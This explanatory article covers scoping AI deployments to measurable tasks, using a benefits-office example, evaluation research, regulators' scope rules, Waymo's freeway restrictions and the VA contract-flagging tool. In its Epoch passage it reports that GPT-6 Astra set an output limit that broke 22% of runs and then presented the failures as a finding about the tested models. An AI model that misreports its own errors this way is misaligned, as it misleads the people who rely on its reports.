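# Scoping AI deployments to measurable tasks: how to check whether a use case is well defined and whether its outputs are accurate

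## What it means to scope an AI deployment

Scoping an AI deployment means deciding which work an AI system will do in an organisation and how people there will tell whether it has done that work properly. This is harder with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, than it was with older software. A spam filter sorts mail into spam and legitimate messages, and anyone who checks the results can count the mistakes. A general-purpose language model has no single job. It can draft a complaint, summarise a contract or plan a holiday, and it returns fluent text each time. Because the product has no built-in definition of success, the organisation that deploys it has to provide one.

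An organisation may deploy AI with only a broad aim, such as "help staff with correspondence". Suppose a benefits office buys a chatbot for this purpose, and six months later the director asks whether it works. The staff can say how often they use it and whether they like it, but they can't list its mistakes, because the aim is too broad for any single output to count as one. A narrower task would be to decide whether a letter reports a change of circumstances, such as a new job or address. Two clerks can read a letter, agree on the answer and compare it with the model's. The clerks will disagree about some letters, but the office will then know which ones and can write a rule for them.

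A *use case* is a stated purpose for which an organisation uses an AI system, with its users and setting, such as "help staff with correspondence". A *task* is a repeatable piece of work with a stated input, a stated output and a way to tell a good output from a bad one, such as spotting changes of circumstances. One use case usually contains several tasks. A *task specification* defines a task in writing by stating its inputs and outputs, the cases it includes and excludes, its users, and the consequences of an error.

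A scope can be too narrow. Sorting letters is only part of what staff do with correspondence, so a system could sort them very well without making the office as a whole work any better. A good scope is small enough to test but still connected to the reason for buying the system.

### From purpose to criterion

Judging whether an AI product serves its purpose involves several decisions that people tend to conflate. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), a study of how teams evaluate AI products, distinguishes them. A *construct* is the quality that someone wants to know about, such as accuracy or usefulness. A *measurement* makes the construct observable, and a *criterion* sets the level that counts as good enough. In the paper's example, accuracy is the construct, the F1 score is one way to measure it, and "F1 > 0.95" is a criterion. (The F1 score combines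 the share of flagged cases that deserved a flag and the share of deserving cases that got one into a single number between 0 and 1.) The paper reserves the word "metric" for measurements that produce numbers, so an expert's opinion is a measurement but not a metric. The word *measure* covers both.

With the purpose and the task placed in front, the letter example makes a chain of five decisions.

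| Decision | Letter example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Payments keep up with changes in people's lives |
| Task | Say whether a letter reports a change of circumstances |
| Construct | Completeness: the system finds the letters that report a change |
| Measure | The share of change-reporting letters that the system flagged |
| Criterion | At least 98% (an invented figure) |

Each row needs its own argument, and a mistake in one can be hard to notice when the others are done well. A system that flagged every letter would score 100% on this measure and save nobody any work, so completeness can't be the only construct. With a criterion of 98%, the office accepts that it will overlook two in every hundred letters that report a change, and it can't determine from any statistic whether that is tolerable. Van der Maden and colleagues write that a threshold embeds values about acceptable performance.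 Google's *Measuring success*, a guide for people who plan machine-learning projects, similarly describes "acceptability goals", such as incorrect output in less than 0.1% of cases.

Even specialists often confuse a construct with its measure. In earlier research that van der Maden and colleagues review, practitioners asked about their quality goals talked about perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The same confusion can happen with "helpfulness". If one team judges it by completion rates and another by satisfaction scores, they can disagree about a product without noticing that they measured different things.

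The step from purpose to task needs at least as much scrutiny as the later steps, because a model can do its task well and still fail its purpose. In a hypothetical example from Google, a company builds a model to predict which customers will leave, so that it can make them an offer in time. The model reaches 95% prediction quality, but revenue stays flat and more customers leave than before. One possible explanation is that the model can identify these customers only within seven days of their departure, too late for an offer to work. Similarly, sorting letters perfectly would not help if the flagged ones went back into the same queue.

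In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) propose that an organisation collect the worries of people who will use the system, are accountable for it or are affected by its results, and turn those worries into named constructs before anyone picks a measure. Without this, they argue, people credit or blame the model for effects that came from workload or incentives, and they rely on measures that look rigorous but drift away from what matters. Their worked example is a rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. They map one worry, "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?", to the construct "productivity".

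That label is, if anything, vaguer than the question it replaces. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure stops short of final metrics. Their rail operator is an illustration, so the paper offers no evidence that following the procedure helps organisations choose better. Their "linking mechanism", a written account of how the system's output is supposed to lead to the result, is probably more useful. In the hiring case, a ranking affects decisions partly because tired reviewers read the top of the list first. Someone who had written that down would know to monitor the reviewers as well as the scores.

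### Four questions, in order

An organisation that has worked through the chain still has to answer four questions to find out whether the deployment is any good. Each question depends on the answer to the one before it.

1. Is the task defined? Two competent people with the same specification and the same input should mostly agree on which outputs are acceptable. If they don't, an accuracy figure depends largely on who did the marking.
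2. Are the outputs right? To find out, the organisation needs a *test set*: a collection of cases with marking rules or *reference answers*, the answers that markers treat as correct. It also needs a criterion that it fixed before it saw the results.
3. Is the work better once the organisation counts the checking? People spend time and money verifying and correcting AI outputs, and this *checking cost* can swallow whatever the system saves. The comparison also needs a *baseline*, meaning how well, how fast and at what cost people do the work without the system.
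4. Does it stay better? The supplier may replace the model, the incoming cases may change, and staff may check less carefully once they have grown used to the tool.

The third question should not come first, even though organisations mostly buy these systems to save time, because a time saving means little if nobody knows how many of the faster outputs were wrong. *Activity measures* are counts of use or output, such as logins, documents produced or tokens (the short pieces of text in which suppliers usually bill). They are convenient because the software collects them automatically, but they can rise just as quickly when the outputs are bad.

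### Testing a model and testing a product

An organisation can rarely answer any of the four questions from an AI model's published scores. Most of these scores come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of test problems that researchers give to a model on its own. But the organisation will use a product, which includes the model, the instructions it receives, the documents it can draw on, the interface, and the people who type the requests and decide what to do with the replies. Van der Maden and colleagues distinguish model-level evaluation, which tests the model alone, from product-level evaluation, which tests all of these parts together.

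A model's good benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well a product built on it will perform. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested two models, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Paid participants also answered the same questions by chatting with one of the models, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points on average. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points for those who went straight to the chatbot and to 5 points for those who had first tried the question themselves. This was partly because people phrased questions less completely than the benchmark does, which lowered accuracy. They also caught some of the models' mistakes, and the weaker model made more of them.

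Accuracy in the usual benchmark format, in which the model may reply only with a letter, differed from the accuracy of people using AI by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points. The exact sizes won't carry over to current deployments, because both models are now far behind the best ones and answering quiz questions for a bonus differs from handling a caseload as a clerk. But the same mechanism probably applies wherever a person chooses what to ask the model and what to believe.

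Today's strongest models show a related gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested leading models on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking points on average. In the terms above, 65% is the measure and 100% is the criterion. The paper counts this result as a failure because somebody would have had to reject or revise the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models under test. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested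 six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index, and found that none met the employee standard.

These are one small organisation's judgements of its own kind of work. The average also excludes basic chart-making, which Epoch removed from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart at the first try most of the time. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. The example favours narrow scoping. Hong and colleagues found that the models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, and Epoch was able to start handing over a task whose output a person can judge by looking at it.

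An organisation can still use benchmarks to shortlist models, but not to predict the effects of changing its product, including switching to a newer model. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that kept older models running alongside newer ones because it had developed its instructions and tests around the older models' behaviour, and an upgrade could break them.

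### How developers test in practice

The most detailed figures on practice come from Microsoft. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, October 2024) reports on 26 interviews with people who build language models into the company's products, followed by a survey. The researchers emailed 12,878 employees and received 332 responses, a rate below 3%, of which 182 went to the part of the survey on language models. Of the respondents, 76.6% reported manual effort in evaluation, 46.5% said the choice of metrics tends to be ad hoc, and 36.3% said teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or use them inconsistently.

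Van der Maden and colleagues cite both numbers in ways the original source doesn't support. They describe the 76.6% as a share of the effort that teams spend, and the 36.3% as the share of teams that do have proper mechanisms.

Manual testing can be a valid form of measurement when a person checks outputs against a written standard. Van der Maden and colleagues, who interviewed 19 practitioners, defend even informal "vibe checks" as a necessary response to unpredictable models. The ad hoc choice of metrics is more worrying, because it means that teams defined the construct they wanted to measure only afterwards, or not at all. Nahar and colleagues also found that about half of respondents (50.6%) had tried using a language model to score subjective qualities such as fluency, but only 33.8% had tried setting clear rubrics and scoring rules. This suggests that some teams automated scoring before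 deciding what counted as a good output.

This is weak evidence about organisations in general, because it comes from one company in 2024 and the response rate was low. But later studies with different samples point the same way. Pan and colleagues used 20 case studies and a survey that ran until late 2025 to study AI agents, systems in which a model carries out several steps with software tools. Among respondents with a system in live or pilot use, 80% of those who gave their reasons wanted higher productivity. Only 39% compared the agent with existing software or with people doing the work, while 26% said no meaningful baseline existed. Three-quarters of the case-study teams had no set of test tasks with expected outputs.

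Some of this is excusable, because the old way of working often mixed several programs with human steps, which makes a clean comparison difficult. A team that automates insurance approvals may also learn of a mistake only when a payment or a patient's treatment is delayed. Still, most of these teams wanted a productivity gain, and many had no comparison that could show one. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products and found that 25.9% had no explicit evaluation criteria and 63% had low confidence that a model update improved their product.

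All of these respondents build AI products professionally. An office that buys a finished chatbot is likely to be less able to evaluate it. Holmes and colleagues note that many organisations adopting AI have no evaluation staff and use whatever tools are available.

In Nahar and colleagues' Microsoft study, 29.6% of survey respondents complained of a lack of specification, so perhaps most teams had one. But one interviewee said the hardest thing had been to answer "What is a bug?", and that the team had argued over it many times. In conventional software, a bug is a departure from the specification. A team that has never written down what a good output looks like has no agreed standard for settling whether something is a bug.

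## Turning a broad aim into a defined task

The people who know what a good output looks like are often not the people who buy the software. In a benefits office, clerks know which letters cause trouble and supervisors know which mistakes lead to appeals, but a manager who talks only to the supplier will hear about neither. Holmes and colleagues propose context specification, a structured procedure for collecting this knowledge.

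### Collecting the concerns

The procedure begins with *inputs*. A team lists the people with a stake in the system, including those it will affect, and gathers existing documentation, including process maps, policies, logs, the supplier's description and any legal duties. The rail operator in the paper's example has 1,000 employees and hires controllers across 20 regions. The job is safety-critical, and there are many applications and little time. The ranking tool would include a chatbot that HR staff could ask about individual candidates.

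The next step is *elicitation*, in which the team asks people what matters to them through interviews, workshops and surveys. Documents describe the official procedure but rarely cover informal workarounds, incentives or the effects of time pressure. Holmes and colleagues write that the team typically needs direct contact with staff to learn about these. They allow the team to use a language model to summarise the documents and suggest topics, as a complement to the interviews.

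*Systematisation* turns the answers into constructs. The team groups similar concerns, drops some, and gives the rest neutral names and definitions that different people will read the same way. It then links each construct to *indicators*, which are things someone could observe. The rail example yields four concerns.

| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The tool may create rework instead of saving time | Productivity | Staff hours per finished shortlist, including corrections |
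| Staff may lean on the tool and lose skills | Over-reliance | How often, and in which direction, staff override the ranking |
| Liability may shift to frontline workers | Accountability | Who answers for a bad hire after accepting the tool's ranking |
| Some people may gain while others take on new risks | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for comparable applicants from different groups |

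The first two columns and the override indicator come from Holmes and colleagues, and the other indicators are illustrations. Even the override rate is ambiguous, because staff may rarely override a ranking either because they rely on it too much or because it is good. To distinguish the two, the operator would need to know how often staff override wrong rankings. The rate also doesn't measure the loss of skills, which is the second half of that concern.

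The team records its findings in a *context brief*. In the brief for the rail operator, the team notes that HR staff can accept, override or escalate a ranking, that they are starting to trust the top-ranked candidates by default, and that the selection criteria may not match the skills a controller needs during a disruption. The team also lists what nobody knows yet, including whether the software records overrides. A brief also separates questions that a computer test can answer from those that require watching people at work. Over-reliance under time pressure is in the second group because testing the model alone could not reveal it.

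Holmes and colleagues write that the method still has to be tried in real deployments, where time, staff and budget are limited. They also acknowledge that it requires decent internal documents and people with the skills to run it. A small office could probably get much of the benefit from a few interviews and a two-page brief, but nobody has tested that either.

### Writing the task specification

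A context brief records what matters in a setting, but it is too broad to test. The office then has to choose a task and define it on one page.

Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 letters a month, and about 500 of them (5%) report a change of circumstances. Today a sorting clerk reads each letter and sends it either to the team that handles changes or to general enquiries. Interviewees repeatedly complain that some changes reach the wrong team, so people receive the wrong payment for months. The office therefore makes flagging these letters its first task and drafting replies its second. All the figures in this example are invented.

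| Field | Task 1: flag changes | Task 2: draft replies |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One letter with its enclosures | One reply to one letter |
| Input | The scanned text | The text, the flag from task 1 and the claimant's record |
| Output | "Change" or "no change", plus the sentence that reports the change | A draft that answers each question and states what happens next |
| Cases covered | Letters in English from claimants | The same letters |
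| Cases excluded | Appeals, other languages, unreadable scans | The same, plus complaints and letters that mention a danger to someone |
| Who acts on the output | The changes team takes flagged letters and general enquiries takes the rest | A clerk corrects and signs every draft |
| Cost of each error | Missed change: a wrong payment, perhaps for months. False flag: about 3 minutes of a clerk's time | False statement about entitlement: lost money or an appeal. Omission: a second exchange of letters |
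| If the system declines | A clerk sorts the letter the same day | A clerk writes the reply |
| Baseline | 3 minutes a letter (500 hours a month); clerks find 96% of changes | 12 minutes a reply (2,000 hours a month); 3% of replies contain a factual error |

Several of these entries involve choices that are easy to overlook. In task 1, the system has to return both its verdict and the sentence that reports the change, because a clerk can check one sentence in seconds. The specification also needs a rule for letters that mention a change in passing. If a woman asks about a payment date and adds that her son has moved out, her letter counts as reporting a change.

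Exclusions can make the system look better than it is. An office could raise its accuracy figure by excluding every letter with difficult handwriting, which would leave the clerks with the hardest part of the work. So whenever the office reports an accuracy figure, it should also report the share of letters it excluded.

How serious an error is depends on who acts on the output. A missed change is serious here because the general enquiries team answers questions and doesn't look for changes. If that team also checked each letter for changes, a miss would usually delay things by a few days, but the office would lose much of the time it hoped to save on sorting.

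The office's earlier criterion of finding at least 98% of changes means missing at most 10 of the 500 letters each month. The office can judge how strict this is by comparing it with the baseline, which is how well the clerks do now. They find 96% and miss 20, so meeting the criterion would mean at least halving the number of misses. The office has to measure this baseline before the launch, because afterwards nobody will be sorting letters by hand in the normal way.

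Task 2 is much harder to define. Two clerks can check whether a draft answers each question, but they may disagree about whether it is clear or kind enough. This is a good reason to begin with the flags, even though replies take four times as many hours.

### How regulators define purpose and scope

Regulators in several fields ask for something close to a task specification. They differ on who must write it and whether it comes with a required level of performance.

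The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance from the US medicines regulator, comes closest to the page above. It covers AI models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first states the "question of interest", the decision that the model will help to make. It then defines the "context of use", which covers what the model will predict, how people will use the result, and what other evidence they will consider. The FDA adapted these ideas from an older engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices.

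The company uses the context of use to work out the *model risk*, which has two parts. "Decision consequence" is the harm that would follow from a wrong decision, and "model influence" is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. The FDA illustrates them with two hypothetical cases.

In the first example, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours. The model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second example, a model inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of a drug. The consequence of an error is also high, because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the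 model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

The benefits office could use the same reasoning. It can't make a missed change less harmful to the claimant, but it can reduce the system's influence by having a clerk read a sample of the unflagged letters. The sample wouldn't catch every miss, but it would show the office when misses became more common.

The guidance is a non-binding draft from January 2025. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have since released ten guiding principles for AI in drug development (FDA, 2026).

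The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes the provider responsible for defining what an AI system is for. The Act calls this the "intended purpose", meaning the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material all count as evidence of that purpose, so a provider can't promise a use in a brochure and disclaim it in the manual. For high-risk systems, the instructions must also state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't specify a number, so the buyer receives a measure but still has to decide on a criterion.

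These rules could affect the benefits office, because the 2024 text classes systems that help public authorities evaluate eligibility for benefits as high-risk. It exempts systems that pose no significant risk and perform only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. The flagging system might qualify, provided it doesn't profile people, but a system that recommended cutting a payment probably would not. An office that used a general-purpose chatbot for a high-risk purpose could also take on the legal duties of a provider.

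None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the official journal on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the rules on which systems count as high-risk and the duty to declare accuracy.

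The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and Map concerns scope. An organisation that follows Map documents the system's intended purpose and setting, the specific tasks it will support, the limits of its knowledge, how people will oversee its output, and its expected benefits and costs, including the costs of errors. The organisation should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

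Map is broader than the FDA's context of use, since it applies to any AI system in any sector, but it has less force because no regulator checks the result. Its most useful feature for a buyer may be that the organisation maps the context before it measures anything and can abandon the project at that point.

### Driverless cars and the limits of a written scope

Makers of driverless cars have to state where and when their vehicles can drive themselves. They call this the *operational design domain*, which California's rules define as the conditions in which a system is designed to operate properly, such as the area, type of road, speed, weather and time of day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) would require manufacturers to identify the domain in their permit application and drive a set number of test miles inside it.

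Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in August, describes a very wide domain that includes freeways, city streets and rural roads at every speed limit, at all hours and in all rain and fog. The main exclusion is widespread snow or ice on the road. Waymo reserves the right to restrict its cars further at certain times or around certain road features. When a car meets conditions outside its limits, the software should be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", for example by stopping in a safe place. The domain description does not mention construction zones.

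Construction zones then became the problem. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026, filed a recall report in June that described more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones, and resumed the rides later in the year. On November 5, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

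The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving from November 11. A spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). City-street rides and freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel continued. When the order became public in mid-November, the DMV gave no date for lifting it. It first wants Waymo to show that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

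A scope defined by categories can miss problems that occur in more than one of them. Waymo's statement describes roads mostly by permanent features, so a freeway with a closed lane still counts as a freeway. The cars failed in a temporary condition that can occur on more than one type of road. The benefits office could make the same mistake if it defined its scope by type of letter, such as "letters from claimants", when the difficulty comes from something that can affect any type, such as a badly scanned page.

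However, adding "no construction zones" to the document would not have solved the problem. A car can only follow an exclusion if it detects that the exclusion applies, and a car that misreads the cones will drive on. The same is true of any system that should decline certain cases. To check whether the system declines letters outside its scope, the office should include some in its test set and count "declined" as the right answer for them.

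The DMV's order bans the cars from freeways, which is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a car is on one. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a car has interpreted a work zone correctly. However, the ban also rules out many trips that would have gone well.

Waymo's overall safety record could not have settled the matter. Potter notes that the company claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. But a Waymo spokesperson said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so that figure would not include it. The crash rate and the DMV's complaint concern different constructs, so Waymo could do well on one and badly on the other.

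### Splitting a workflow into steps

Office work, unlike driving, usually divides into steps. To answer a letter, the benefits office's system has to turn the scan into text, decide whether the letter reports a change, find the right claimant's record and draft a reply. The best places to divide the work are those where a person could write down the correct intermediate result, such as the text of the letter or the claimant's record number. "Understanding the letter" would be a poor step because nobody could check whether the system had done it correctly.

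*Measure What Matters*, a white paper from Scale AI, a Canadian organisation that supports companies' AI projects, gives an example from manufacturing. A company wants to spend less on keeping stock. One model forecasts demand for each product, and a second uses the forecast to recommend orders. The forecast is judged by its average error. The recommendations are judged by whether they obey the company's rules, how close they come to the lowest achievable cost and how stable they are from one planning cycle to the next. The overall operational target is to cut the time that stock sits in the warehouse from 90 days to 81.

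Measuring the two models separately helps the company find the source of a problem, but it doesn't guarantee that they work well together. Both could pass their tests and the company could still run out of stock. If the company judges the second model against the lowest possible cost of meeting the forecast demand, that model can score perfectly and still order the wrong goods when the forecast is wrong. The average error also treats a forecast that is 100 units too high the same as one that is 100 units too low, although the first leaves extra stock in a warehouse and the second leaves customers with nothing to buy.

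A process can also be much less accurate than any of its steps, because errors at different steps can affect different letters. Suppose that each of the office's four steps fails on 5% of letters, or 500 a month. The total number of letters with an error is 500 if all four steps fail on the same letters, and 2,000 if they always fail on different ones. If the failures are independent, about 81% of letters (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) get through all four steps without an error, and roughly 1,850 letters a month do not.

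Even 2,000 isn't a true upper limit, because it holds only if each step performs as well in the chain as in its own test. Testers usually give a step clean inputs, but in the real chain the drafting step receives whatever the earlier steps produce, including text with a missing line or the record of another claimant with the same name.

Steps can also fail in combination even when each one meets its specification. In task 1, a false flag takes about 3 minutes to deal with, so the office might sensibly accept 1,000 false flags a month to find 490 of the 500 changes. Those false flags take 50 hours, compared with the 500 hours that sorting takes now. Then the office adds task 2, and the drafting step treats every flag as true, so it drafts replies thanking 1,000 people for changes they never reported. If clerks have to rewrite those replies from scratch and each takes 12 minutes, the same false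 flags add another 200 hours of work. The flagging system is no worse than before, but the 3-minute figure in its specification is out of date because the drafting step now acts on its output.

The missed changes have a similar effect. A man writes to ask about a payment date and mentions his new job. The system misses the change and drafts a polite, accurate answer about the date. He may reasonably take the reply to mean that the office knows about the job and has no objection. A marker who compared the draft with its inputs would find nothing wrong.

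The office can catch such failures by running the same letters through three tests. First, it gives each step correct inputs to see how well that step works on its own. Next, it gives each step the actual output of the previous one, and any drop in quality comes from errors in earlier steps. Finally, it compares only the finished reply with the original letter. If the steps pass the first test but the replies fail the last, one step is probably making a wrong assumption about another.

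Current language models can often draft a reply to a letter in a single step. This removes some of the handovers where information gets lost, and it may well produce better replies. It also removes the intermediate results that would help the office locate a mistake. The office could have the model output a flag along with the draft, but the draft might not match the flag, so the office would have to check that the two agree.

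### What a narrow scope leaves out

*Define your specific problem*, a guidance page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), makes the usual argument for narrow scoping, which is that a narrower use case lets an organisation assess risks and measure performance more precisely. The main objection is that the organisation may then stop looking at anything outside the scope, where the largest effects could be.

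Some of those effects come from the way jobs bundle tasks together. A clerk who sorts letters may also notice signs that one writer is about to lose their home, or that five others are complaining about the same confusing form. None of this appears in the specification for task 1, because nobody thought of it as part of sorting. When the system takes over, nobody notices these things anymore, but the test results still look excellent because no output was wrong.

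AI can also affect people in other parts of the workflow. Holmes and colleagues warn that organisations often can't see whether AI creates value or merely shifts burdens elsewhere. For example, faster replies might lead to more follow-up calls, handled by staff who were never part of the test. Staff may also discover a use for a general-purpose model that its buyer didn't have in mind and that is worth more than the planned one, including work that nobody had time for before. An office that let the model only flag letters would miss these benefits.

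Supporters of narrow scoping can reply that an organisation can both explore and test, as long as it keeps the two separate. The benefits office might give ten clerks a general chatbot for six weeks, with a rule that someone must read everything it writes before it leaves the office. The aim would be to find out which pieces of work the clerks keep using it for, and whether the office could write a specification for any of them. This would produce a short list of candidate tasks, but it would not show whether the tool works, because nobody would have marked the outputs.

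Without a time limit, an exploration easily turns into a deployment that nobody decided on. The office in the opening example had in effect been exploring for six months, with no question to answer and no end date.

This reply deals well with unforeseen uses but less well with unforeseen effects. Six weeks is too short for clerks to lose a skill or for wrong payments to come to light, and ten volunteers won't reveal much about the people who answer the phones. To detect these effects, the office needs a few measures from outside the task, such as the number of repeat calls and appeals, and needs to start collecting them before the launch. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for real-world evaluation that includes a context specification stage, suggests recruiting people who don't use the AI system, because it can affect them too. In the benefits office, that would mean talking to claimants and phone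 staff, and asking the former sorting clerks what they used to notice.

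## Testing whether the task has a right answer

Two people can read a specification that looks complete and still disagree about the right answer. The easiest way to check is to have two competent people work through the same cases independently, using only the specification, and compare their answers before anyone tries an AI system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for software developers, sets the same standard for a good task, which is that two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on whether an output passes.

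A capable AI system can score poorly because a task is vague. Anthropic's guide gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks. If the task is to write a script, but the instructions don't specify where to save it and the automatic check only covers one location, an AI agent can fail even if its script is correct.

### Two clerks and 400 letters

The benefits office could draw 400 letters at random from a month's post and give copies to two sorting clerks who didn't write the specification (all figures in this example are invented). Each clerk decides whether a letter reports a change of circumstances and marks the sentence that reports it. They don't discuss the letters until both have finished. At 3 minutes a letter, this takes 40 hours of staff time. The clerks review the letters before the AI does because people who have just read a fluent AI answer may adopt its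 interpretation of the rule.

| | Clerk B: change | Clerk B: no change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A: change | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Clerk A: no change | 6 | 374 | 380 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The clerks agree on 388 letters, or 97%, but nearly all of that agreement comes from letters that neither clerk flagged. Two clerks who each flagged 20 letters at random would still agree on about 90% of all the letters.

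*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p_o is the share of cases on which two people agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Each clerk flags 5% of the letters. By chance, both would flag a letter 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05) and both would pass it 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so p_e is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The clerks disagreed on 3% of letters, about a third of the 9.5% expected by chance.

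It is harder to say whether 0.68 is good enough. A popular scale calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a medical study that uses the scale, describes its categories as arbitrary. Kappa also depends on how common the flagged cases are. If half of the 400 letters had reported a change and the clerks had still disagreed on 12, kappa would have been 0.94. Another version of kappa, which sets chance agreement at 50%, gives 0.94 for the original letters too. Anyone who reports a kappa should therefore say which version it is and how common the flagged cases were. The 0.68 is also an estimate from a sample of 400 letters, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.85.

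Vanbelle and colleagues recommend looking specifically at agreement on rare cases. The clerks agreed on only 14 of the 26 letters that at least one of them flagged, or 54%. By the paper's rule of thumb, agreement of 50% or less is no better than a coin toss.

This affects the office's criterion that the system should find at least 98% of changes. If the office treats clerk A's answers as correct, clerk B finds 14 of the 20 changes, or 70%, and a system that copied clerk B perfectly would also score 70%. The baseline claim that clerks find 96% of changes also depends on whose reading of each letter the office counted as correct.

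### Why the clerks disagree

Next, the clerks go through the 12 disputed letters and work out what caused each disagreement. *Reliability and accuracy of interview data*, which compared repeated interviews from a lung cancer study, similarly traced the differences to contradictory answers, incomplete information, and misreadings by interviewers and by the people who coded the data. For the letters, the causes might look like this.

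| Cause | Letters | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | 5 | A woman starts a job next month. One clerk counts future changes and the other doesn't | Add a rule, with an example |
| Missing information | 3 | A man writes that he is "still at my sister's". Only his record shows whether the office knows that address | Add the record to the input, or allow the answer "can't tell" |
| Slip | 2 | A clerk overlooked a line on the back page | Correct the answer and leave the rule alone |
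| Difference of judgement | 2 | A boy is "mostly" at his father's at the moment | Have someone with authority decide, or always send such letters to a clerk |

A remedy for one cause of disagreement does little for the others. For example, more training won't help a clerk find information that isn't in the letter. To find out whether a disagreement came from a slip, the office can show each clerk the letter again without revealing the other's answer. A clerk who says "I missed that line" made a slip, while one who defends the original answer probably read the rule differently. Without this check, managers may be tempted to blame every disagreement on a slip, because then nobody has to rewrite the specification.

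Sometimes people disagree because one of them uses a different threshold. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. On average, any two of them agree on 73% of the recordings. But one calls 60% of them abnormal, while the others call between 30% and 45% abnormal. Without that person, average agreement rises to 88%. The group should find out why that person differs before overruling them, since they might be right. The two clerks each flagged 20 letters, so they don't have this problem.

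Once the office has revised the specification, the clerks should repeat the test on fresh letters, because they wrote the new rules to fit the original letters. Suppose they now both flag 18 letters and each flags 2 more alone. Kappa rises to 0.89, and they agree on 18 of the 22 letters that either flagged, but clerk B would still find only 90% of clerk A's changes. The office still needs a third person to settle the four letters they disagree on before a criterion of 98% is meaningful.

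### The "munchable" contracts

Skipping this test can have serious results. In March 2025, software engineer Sahil Lavingia joined the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, and worked on contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). That June, the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that he had written the first version of an AI tool on his second day. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning inessential.

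ProPublica also obtained Lavingia's instructions to the model. The instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag diversity programmes, but they did not define "core medical/benefits" or what counted as a diversity programme. A later passage described patient care in more detail but still left the model to judge which medical equipment was "critical" and which prices were "reasonable". The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words.

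It flagged an internet service for VA offices because it was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It failed to extract any information about another contract, for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely, and flagged that one too. In the office's terms, the internet service looks like a case of an unclear rule, and the lifts look like a case of missing information.

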